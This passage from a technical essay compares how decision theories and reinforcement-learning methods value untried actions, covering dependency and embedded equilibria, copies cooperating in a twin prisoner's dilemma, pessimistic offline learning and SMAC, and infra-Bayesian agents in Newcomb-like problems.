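Linked mistakes don't always help the players. In Chicken, each driver has an expected payoff of 4 in every equilibrium that gives all four outcomes positive probability. If each driver independently went straight with probability 0.1, they would average 4.05. But each would then expect 4.5 conditional on going straight and 4 conditional on swerving, so the oracle would tell both to go straight, and they could not sustain the higher average.

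In Stag Hunt, each hunter gets a payoff of only 1 in every equilibrium that gives all the outcomes positive probability. The equilibrium in which both hunters are certain to hunt the stag is not close to any of these, because almost any mistake there lowers the hunter's payoff by 1.

COEDT and dependency equilibrium can disagree when an agent has more than two moves. The COEDT agent that split a choice between 0, 1/2 and 1 among two smaller agents could settle on 1/2. In a dependency equilibrium, a single player with those options must pick the one worth 1, because each option's payoff is certain. COEDT outcomes with zero probabilities are also much harder to describe fully than fully mixed outcomes, because the description has to account for which limits the oracle can reach.

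### When algebra allows impossible beliefs

Portakal and Windisch study dependency equilibria by writing the requirement that a player's moves have equal conditional expected payoffs as polynomial equations. They multiply out the denominators of the conditional probabilities, so the equations are defined even where a conditional probability would be 0/0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the solutions form two curves, one of which runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, each player's expected payoff rises from 1 to 2 along that curve, so the definition permits every degree of cooperation in between.

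They also find when a game with two players and two moves has fully mixed equilibria arbitrarily close to an outcome in which neither player randomizes. Apart from some special payoffs, this happens when each player's payoff lies strictly between what they would get by switching alone and what they would get if both switched. Mutual cooperation meets the condition because its payoff of 2 lies between the 3 from defecting alone and the 1 from mutual defection. Hunting the stag together doesn't, because a hunter who switches to hares gets 1 whether or not the other hunter also switches.

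After multiplying out, an outcome with probability 1 turns every equation into 0 = 0, so it always counts as a solution, even if no player would accept it. To decide which of these solutions are equilibria, Portakal and Windisch return to limits, but their definition differs from Spohn's in two ways.

They require all of a player's moves to have the same expected payoff in the limit, including moves with probability zero, whereas Spohn lets an untried move be worse. In Stag Hunt, their requirement rules out hunting the stag together as an equilibrium, because that yields 2 and hunting hares always yields 1. They also widen the definition by allowing the sequence that approaches the equilibrium to contain numbers that aren't probabilities, such as negative or complex numbers. For most payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is then a dependency equilibrium, and the limits match the solutions of the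 polynomial equations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the wider definition also allows an outcome in which one player is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect. The cooperating player gets 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting. For defecting to also give 0, the other player would have to defect with a conditional probability of 150%. The wider definition helps mathematicians study the shape of the solutions, but here it doesn't describe beliefs that anyone could hold.

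### Supplying the missing probabilities

Meulemans and colleagues apply limits to their self-predicting agents, which learn over many rounds. When an agent's model becomes certain of the agent's policy, a conditional completion supplies the missing probabilities for other actions. It uses a sequence of models that give every finite history and action a positive probability:

probability of e given history h and action a = the limit of that probability in the models

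Here e is what the agent observes next. The models must approach the original model, but it doesn't determine the limit, as Ann and Ben's two kinds of slip show.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent can use its own completion. As in self-confirming equilibrium, an agent's predictions only have to be right about what actually happens. The difference is that an agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about a choice another agent makes simultaneously.

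That difference matters even when the agents know their payoffs and see every move. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in such repeated games, if each agent treats the others' choices as independent of its own, any play that results from false beliefs about untried actions could also come from a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show that this result fails with linked beliefs, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no equilibrium with shared, fixed counterfactuals can produce.

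To fix the counterfactuals, they add a distribution q over the worlds that are possible given how the agents are related. The relation might come from shared genes, or from a designer who runs the same program in every agent. All the agents know q, and q gives every history a positive probability. If v is the true distribution of what an agent does and observes, the completion uses the mixture

(1 − ε) × v + ε × q

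and lets ε go to zero. Where v gives an action a positive probability, its own conditional probabilities remain in the limit. Where v gives the action probability zero, only q contributes, and ε cancels:

[ε × q(a and e)] / [ε × q(a)] = q(e given a)

The cancellation removes the earlier difficulty with mistakes whose probabilities shrink at different speeds. The probabilities of all the rare events now shrink at the same rate, and q determines their relative sizes.

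An embedded equilibrium is a set of policies that are each best according to this completion, in a world that q allows. Suppose Ann and Ben are certain to cooperate, and q gives probability 0.49 to mutual cooperation, 0.49 to mutual defection and 0.01 to each outcome in which only one player defects. Given that Ann defects, Ben defects with probability 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2 × 0.98 = 1.04, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If q instead makes the players' choices independent and has each cooperate with probability 0.9, defecting is worth 2.8 and cooperation is not an equilibrium, even though Ann and Ben act the same way in both cases.

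### How two copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also show how agents could form such beliefs. In their repeated twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent play each other without knowing at first that they are copies, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives prior probability α to the other being a copy, and assumes that if the other isn't a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same collection of policies.

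Because the agents really are copies, they always make the same move. Each matching move supports the copy hypothesis. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves so far. The probability that the other is a copy is then

α / [α + (1 − α) × m]

The agent's own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates by this same amount. By the condition found for Ann, the agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

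Suppose α is 0.1, and m falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 after one, two, three and four rounds of mutual defection. The probability of a copy is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. But m can't fall to zero if the collection includes a policy that always defects. If m levels off at 0.05, agents with α below about 0.048 never cooperate.

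Besides the grain of truth mentioned earlier, the convergence theorem for repeated games requires that the game go on forever and that every agent see all actions and know its own payoffs. Each agent must also give every finite history a positive probability and choose optimally given its beliefs. Under these conditions, for any positive ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, and its predictions of actual play are within ε of the truth.

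If the agents also all start from the same mixture of hypotheses, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. This assumption is demanding because real agents rarely share a complete prior.

The agents' accurate predictions don't show that their counterfactuals are right. Suppose we replace one copy with an unrelated program that defects for four rounds and then cooperates whatever happens. The remaining agent sees the same history as before and cooperates for the same reason, and its beliefs still contain a grain of truth. But if it defected in the sixth round, it would get 3, not the little more than 1 that it expects. Because of this mistaken expectation, it keeps cooperating and never discovers the error.

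When the payoffs are unknown, the beliefs are even less constrained. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any world, forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs and some completion.

### Is q a fact about the agents?

A causal decision theorist objects that q treats evidence as if it were influence. Ann and Ben choose at the same time, so Ann's choice can't change Ben's. Whatever Ben does, she gets 1 more by defecting. If she learns that they are copies, she can predict that both will do the same thing, but she still can't control what Ben does.

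Meulemans and colleagues answer that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world it predicts, so modeling its choice as an outside intervention discards useful evidence. They prefer to call their stricter equilibrium a "common knowledge" concept rather than an objective one, because judging untried behavior always requires assuming what else would change.

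This answer is convincing for predictions, since an agent that knows it has a copy should certainly use its own plans to predict the copy's. It is less convincing as a defense of a particular q, because the causal decision theorist can use the same formula. If q holds the other players' actual policies fixed, a Nash equilibrium also qualifies as an embedded equilibrium, and the formula favors defecting. Both sides can therefore express their views with the formula, but it can't show which view is correct.

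Facts about the agents help to some extent. If an experimenter ran two programs in many other games and they usually made the same choice, that would be good evidence that their choices are linked in a new game. But suppose two machines run a program that always cooperates here. If one machine defected, the most likely cause would be a hardware fault, and most faults affect one machine at a time. A q based on faults would therefore make the slips separate. If we instead imagine that the shared program had a different output, both machines would defect. Even with a complete description of the machines, we couldn't determine which of these changes "if Ann defected" refers to.

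Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses gives agents a reason to expect links between them. A world with two copies of a 100-bit program takes little more than 100 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated 100-bit programs takes about 200. A Solomonoff prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so it gives the world with two copies far more weight than a world with any particular unrelated pair.

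A copy's advantage over all unrelated partners combined is much smaller, because there are so many of them. It depends mainly on how many bits are needed to encode "use the same program again". If that takes 3 bits, the prior odds of a copy are at least about 1 to 8. Those odds would be enough for the agents in the example to start cooperating eventually, but copies might not get enough weight in a language where the instruction took 10 bits.

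Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a Solomonoff prior always links beliefs about the agent's policy to beliefs about its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure program length. For some policies and environments, the link is arbitrarily strong. This makes complete independence hard to defend as a default assumption. The proof doesn't establish how strong the link is between two given agents, which can depend on the choice of language. A strong link in the prior may not affect behavior, since they note that linked and unlinked priors can produce identical predictions.

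## What each method commits an agent to believe

When Ann and Ben are certain to cooperate, their behavior doesn't determine what defecting is worth, so Meulemans and colleagues supply the missing probabilities with a shared distribution q. Every other method also has to get the value of an untried action from somewhere. Some methods produce a belief about the action and others only a rule for choosing, and they differ in what could correct a mistake:

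| Method | Value of an untried action | Belief or rule? | Can the agent ever take it? | What could correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weighting | 0, wherever the reward scale puts zero | Neither, because the formula just omits the action | Yes, if the recorded actions score below 0 | Records from a policy that takes the action |
| Pessimism | The lowest value the analyst considers possible | Usually a rule | Only if that value beats the other scores | New records, or knowledge that rules out the worst case |
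| KL penalty (behavior regularization) | Any estimate, because the penalty overrides it | A rule | Not if its logging probability is zero | A different reference policy |
| Trembling hand | The limit of its value as mistakes become rarer | A belief about what would follow a mistake | Yes, if the limit is the highest value | A better model of the world |
| Epsilon-exploration | A starting guess, then the average result of real trials | A belief | Yes, at random | The agent's own trials, if it survives them |
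| Conditional oracle | The limit of its value as the oracle's errors become rarer | A belief | Yes, if the limit is the highest value | A better model of the world |

### Why a low value helps in one case and hurts in the other

Offline learners do better when they give untried actions low values, because a network's estimates for those actions are often far too high. In the 5-and-10 problem, however, an agent loses 5 dollars by mistakenly giving the 10 a low value. We inferred this contrast, and the four explanations of it below, from separate results in the two fields. We can test each explanation by changing one feature of the problem.

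The source of a gap in the evidence affects how much we can learn from it, but doesn't explain the contrast. The people behind a log may have avoided an action for a good reason, whereas the agent in the 5-and-10 problem avoids the 10 only because it expects to. But suppose the log came from the analyst's own earlier program, which went left every time for no particular reason. A low score for right would still protect the analyst from a network that estimates the value of right at a million. Similarly, if the agent in the 5-and-10 problem has watched 100 strangers take the 5 but can see that the other bill is a genuine 10, it should still take the 10.

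The belief can also control what the agent later observes. An agent that values the $10 at $0 never takes it, so it never sees what taking it pays. This explains why the mistake lasts, but the choice is a mistake even when the agent faces it only once and has nothing left to observe, because the agent still loses $5.

In the 5-and-10 problem, a low value for taking the $10 is probably a mistake because it ignores the payoffs, which the agent already knows. The pessimist's rule scores an action by the lowest payoff consistent with the agent's knowledge. For taking the $10, that payoff is 10, so the agent takes it. If the agent thought the bill could be worth anything from 0 to 20, a score of 0 would be an ordinary precaution. Trembles and conditional oracles help because they restore a value that the agent's model of the world already contains.

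The last candidate is whether the agent can undo a bad trial. An advertising platform can offer an untested bonus to a few users for an hour and then withdraw it. A low score is a reason not to offer the bonus to everyone permanently, but it doesn't rule out the test. In the Scary Door problem, a single trial could destroy the agent. Reversibility therefore affects how much an agent should risk to correct a low value. It doesn't matter in the simple 5-and-10 problem, where the agent doesn't need a trial to learn what the 10 is worth.

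Real cases often fall between these extremes. An agent may have handled many banknotes but suspect that this one is a forgery. It then has some knowledge of the payoff and some reason for caution, and the right value depends on how strong each is.

### Learning from one's own actions

The source of the records affects how far an agent can trust them, although it doesn't explain the contrast. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience can treat conditional probabilities as causal effects. The agent observes whatever led to its actions, so no hidden factor can influence both the actions and the rewards.

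They give a numerical example with the athlete and the coach. The athlete shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the athlete is healthy and close to the goal and the goalkeeper is unwell. The athlete and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2, independently. The coach, who can't see the athlete's health, finds that half of all close shots score. If the coach ordered a shot every time the athlete was close, only a quarter would score, because the athlete would be injured half the time.

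The 1/4 depends on the result of shooting while injured, which the player never does. It is the average of 1/2 for a healthy player and 0 for an injured one, and the 0 comes from the rules of the example, which a real athlete would not have. The athlete's own records would contain no injured shots and would give 0/0, which is undefined. So learning from one's own experience removes hidden common causes but doesn't fill gaps in support.

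*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) presents a later version of the argument that replaces the distinction between online and offline learning with a more precise test. A learner passes if it could itself carry out the policy that produced the data, which requires seeing everything that policy used. A program that learns Go from recorded games passes because it sees the same board the players did, but the coach fails.

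According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an online agent needs no assumptions about the structure of its environment beyond the order of events, and it can use its records to evaluate other policies by importance weighting, as long as those policies take only actions the agent might have taken.

Accurate estimates of causal effects can also lead an agent to a worse policy, as with the exploring learners that learned to take both of Newcomb's boxes. They had learned the effect of taking an action once, but they needed to know the value of taking it consistently.

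An agent can go further and predict its own actions along with everything else it observes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that does this. They consider a simple environment in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in environments without randomness. The proof uses a worst-case sequence that no program could compute and that the agent might never choose. Still, it shows that observing every action and reward does not guarantee that a predictor will learn how they are connected.

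The value of an action can also depend on who calculates the reward. Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) connects reinforcement learning and decision theory by studying an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, the agent's own decision theory determines the choice, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

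If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money, the overseer's theory determines the agent's choice instead. An overseer who uses EDT scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the higher score. If the overseer uses CDT and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, the scores are $500,000 and $501,000, and even an EDT agent takes both. An agent that knows the overseer's formula can therefore calculate the score for an action it has never taken, but that score may be a poor estimate of what the action would achieve.

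### The pessimist and the dogmatist

Extreme pessimism resembles Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which makes an agent expect permanent punishment ("hell") if it departs from one particular policy. Li and colleagues' simulated robots similarly expected the worst possible reward at every step once they left their data. The comparison is an inference, since one paper is about training robots from logs and the other is about ideal Bayesian agents.

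The pessimist can still switch to a better action if the log has enough data on it. Suppose a log contains 900 choices of left with a reward of 5 each, 100 choices of a third action, "middle", with an average reward of 9, and no choices of right. With the Hoeffding penalty used earlier, left scores 4.2 and middle 6.6, so the pessimist switches to middle and gains 4 per choice. A dogmatic agent whose fixed policy is "always left" stays with left because it expects punishment for any departure, even one that has gone well for other people 100 times. Its punishing hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones until the agent itself departs, so reports about others cannot be evidence against it.

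The difference shrinks as the penalty grows. With a large enough penalty, the lower-confidence-bound rule picks left, the most common action, so the two agents make the same choice. The analyst can still reduce the pessimist's penalty at any time, but the dogmatic agent has no reason to revise a belief that fits everything it has seen.

### When an offline agent can act again

*Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* objects to pessimism only when the agent will later learn from its own experience. Its example has two arms, one with 100 recorded pulls and one with none. The researchers trained a set of reward models on this log, and the models' predictions were similar for the recorded arm but varied widely for the other.

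An agent trained across all the models tried the unrecorded arm when it could, remembered the results and adjusted. When the log already contained good behavior, the agent went back to the recorded arm. For comparison, the researchers also built pessimistic agents by subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from each predicted reward.

With larger networks, agents trained offline often get worse when they start acting. De Lara and Shkurti (2026) studied this in *SMAC* on six simulated tasks involving walking, a kitchen and a robotic hand. They trained agents offline with several standard methods, including implicit Q-learning and versions of conservative Q-learning, then online for 200,000 steps on equal amounts of old and new data. On several tasks, performance fell soon after online training began.

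One explanation is that the agent compares real rewards with penalized values, which are on a lower scale. Suppose the true value of the action "left" is 5, but offline training has pushed the agent's estimate down to 2.5. The agent then tries a new action, "down", and gets a reward of 3. It switches to down because 3 is more than 2.5, even though left is better.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this problem by not letting the penalty push values below the returns that the logging policy earned. Left would keep a value of at least 5, so a reward of 3 for down would not change the choice. But Cal-QL didn't prevent the fall on de Lara and Shkurti's kitchen task, so keeping values at a sensible scale wasn't enough there.

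A larger log didn't help either. De Lara and Shkurti generated increasingly large logs in two environments, using a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the log was large enough for offline training to find optimal policies, online training quickly undid what the agent had learned.

De Lara and Shkurti suggest that the fall in reward comes from how the network's parameters change. They mixed the parameters from before and after online training in different proportions and measured the reward that each mixture earned. On the kitchen task and a door-opening task, the mixtures from all the standard methods did worse than the offline agent. A learner that moves gradually from one set of parameters to the other may have to pass through this region of low reward. On a hopping task, three of the four methods tested had no such region, and the same three went online without a fall. De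 Lara and Shkurti acknowledge that training need not follow a straight line between the two sets, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Their own method, SMAC (Score-Matched Actor-Critic), controls the slope of the values instead of subtracting a penalty. It trains the network so that

slope of Q(s, a) ≈ α(s) × slope of ln μ(a | s)

where both slopes show how the quantity changes as the action changes, and α(s) is a learned multiplier for each situation. The right-hand slope, called the score, points toward actions that are common in the log. SMAC estimates it with a separate network that concentrates on recordings with high total rewards.

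Suppose the logged steering angles follow a bell curve centered on 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. The score is −1 at 14 degrees and −2.5 at 20 degrees, so the value falls more steeply the further the agent steers from 10 degrees. de Lara and Shkurti call this structured pessimism. They apply it to randomly chosen actions as well as the agent's own, so it also affects the values of actions that aren't in the log.

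On all six tasks, SMAC agents moved to online training without an initial drop in performance. On four of them, SMAC had 34% to 58% less regret during online training than the best standard method. An older alternative, which keeps the policy close to the data during online training too, also avoids the drop but often ends with a worse policy.

### Were the penalized values beliefs?

These results suggest that the penalized values were not beliefs in the ordinary sense, because more evidence should bring a belief closer to the truth. In conservative Q-learning, the size of the underestimate depends on the action's share of the log, not on the number of records. In SMAC, the value of an unfamiliar angle depends on how often people steered that way, and no reward from that angle supports it.

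But an online learner can still use a penalized value as if it were a belief. In the example with down, the analyst may have meant the 2.5 as a precaution, but the network stores only one number for each action, and the learning rule uses that number as a prediction. The learner has no way to remove the penalty when the reason for caution ends.

An analyst can keep the predicted reward separate from the penalty for uncertainty. In the two-armed example, the penalty is a multiple of the disagreement between the reward models. If one model predicts 2 for the untried arm and another predicts 18, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 8. A cautious analyst can subtract one standard deviation and act on a score of 2, while keeping the prediction of 10 and the uncertainty around it. When the agent is free to experiment, the analyst can set the multiple to zero without retraining the models.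 The prediction of 10 may be wrong, since the log contains nothing about that arm, but a few trials can now correct it.

### Worst cases in a world that predicts the agent

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines pessimism with policy-dependent environments. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that could happen, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, with no probabilities assigned to which one is correct. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picks the policy with the highest value.

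An agent that uses a set of distributions must take some care when learning from observations. Suppose a lamp will turn red or green, and the agent's set contains two distributions, A and B. The probability of red is 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. Green gives a reward of 6 under both. After red, the agent can choose X, which gives 10 under A and 0 under B, or Y, which gives 4 under both.

If the lamp turns red and the agent simply looks at the worst remaining payoff, it chooses Y, because 4 is more than 0. But B made red very unlikely, so it seems wrong to give it full weight. An infra-Bayesian agent scales each payoff by the probability of what it saw and adds the value of what it didn't see:

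| Choice after red | Total under A | Total under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Y | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 | 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.98 | 5 |

It therefore chooses X. It would have made the same plan before the lamp turned on, so seeing the red light gives it no reason to choose differently.

To handle predictors, the theory uses a set of worlds that each contain a fixed prediction of the agent's policy. If the agent contradicts the prediction, the world gives it unlimited reward. In Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, the values are:

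| Agent takes | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Both boxes | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes only the opaque box. It never expects the unlimited reward, because it considers only the worst world for each choice, and the prediction is always correct in that world. This method gives impossible outcomes the highest value so that they are never the worst case, whereas pessimistic offline learning gives unknown outcomes the lowest value so that the agent avoids them.

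One can object that this builds the answer into the model, since the modeler could delete the worlds with wrong predictions. That would be enough in Newcomb's problem, where EDT gives the same answer. The theory is more useful where the best policy includes an action that looks bad by the time the agent takes it. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, but an agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

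*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the unlimited reward with missing probability. When an action contradicts a prediction, that branch ends and its probability disappears. The post uses losses instead of rewards, so a missing branch adds nothing to the worst-case loss. In XOR Blackmail, a termite infestation has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1 million, and the blackmailer asks for $1,000. On average, a policy of paying costs $10,990 and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, so the agent refuses.

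The method can still fail when policies differ only in an event that never happens. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box with $1 million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the box full. An agent that would leave the $1,000 should always find the box full. But the set also includes a world where the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, so it leaves the second one empty. The agent never sees a full box in that world and so can't contradict the prediction, which means the world stays in the set as the worst case. The agent therefore expects an empty box whatever it plans to do with a full one, and it has no reason to prefer the plan of leaving the $1,000.

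The post restores the better plan by adding noise. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability 0.01 even when it expects the agent to take both. Whenever this happens, an agent that takes only the full box contradicts the prediction. If the prediction were wrong in every round, the probability of no contradiction would be 37% after 100 rounds and less than 0.005% after 1,000. Over enough rounds, the worst case becomes a world in which the predictor is mostly right about the agent. The noise works like a real tremble, except that the predictor makes the mistake.

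### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported experiments with a working infra-Bayesian agent. In one, the agent chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or 0. An unknown process sets each arm's probability of paying 1 anew every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had paid more in every earlier round, because past rounds don't help predict the next.

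Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme case, so some picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm. The result therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on an arbitrary prior, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes contain $1 and $10. If the predictor is correct with probability p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 11 − 10p, so one box is better when p is above 0.55. The agent followed this rule. But the researchers gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also didn't need unlimited reward, because they calculated the value of each policy directly.

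A third experiment tested learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always picked the arm with the highest expected reward:

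| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, since the arms differ by 0.4 per pull. It identified the better arm but avoided it, so it collected almost no evidence that the arm was safe.

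The agent also depends on its designer's choices. A Bayesian designer must choose a probability for the risky world, while an infra-Bayesian designer must decide whether to include that world in the set. If Aryal and colleagues had left it out, their agent would have pulled the dangerous arm as readily as the Bayesian agent that expected it to be safe.
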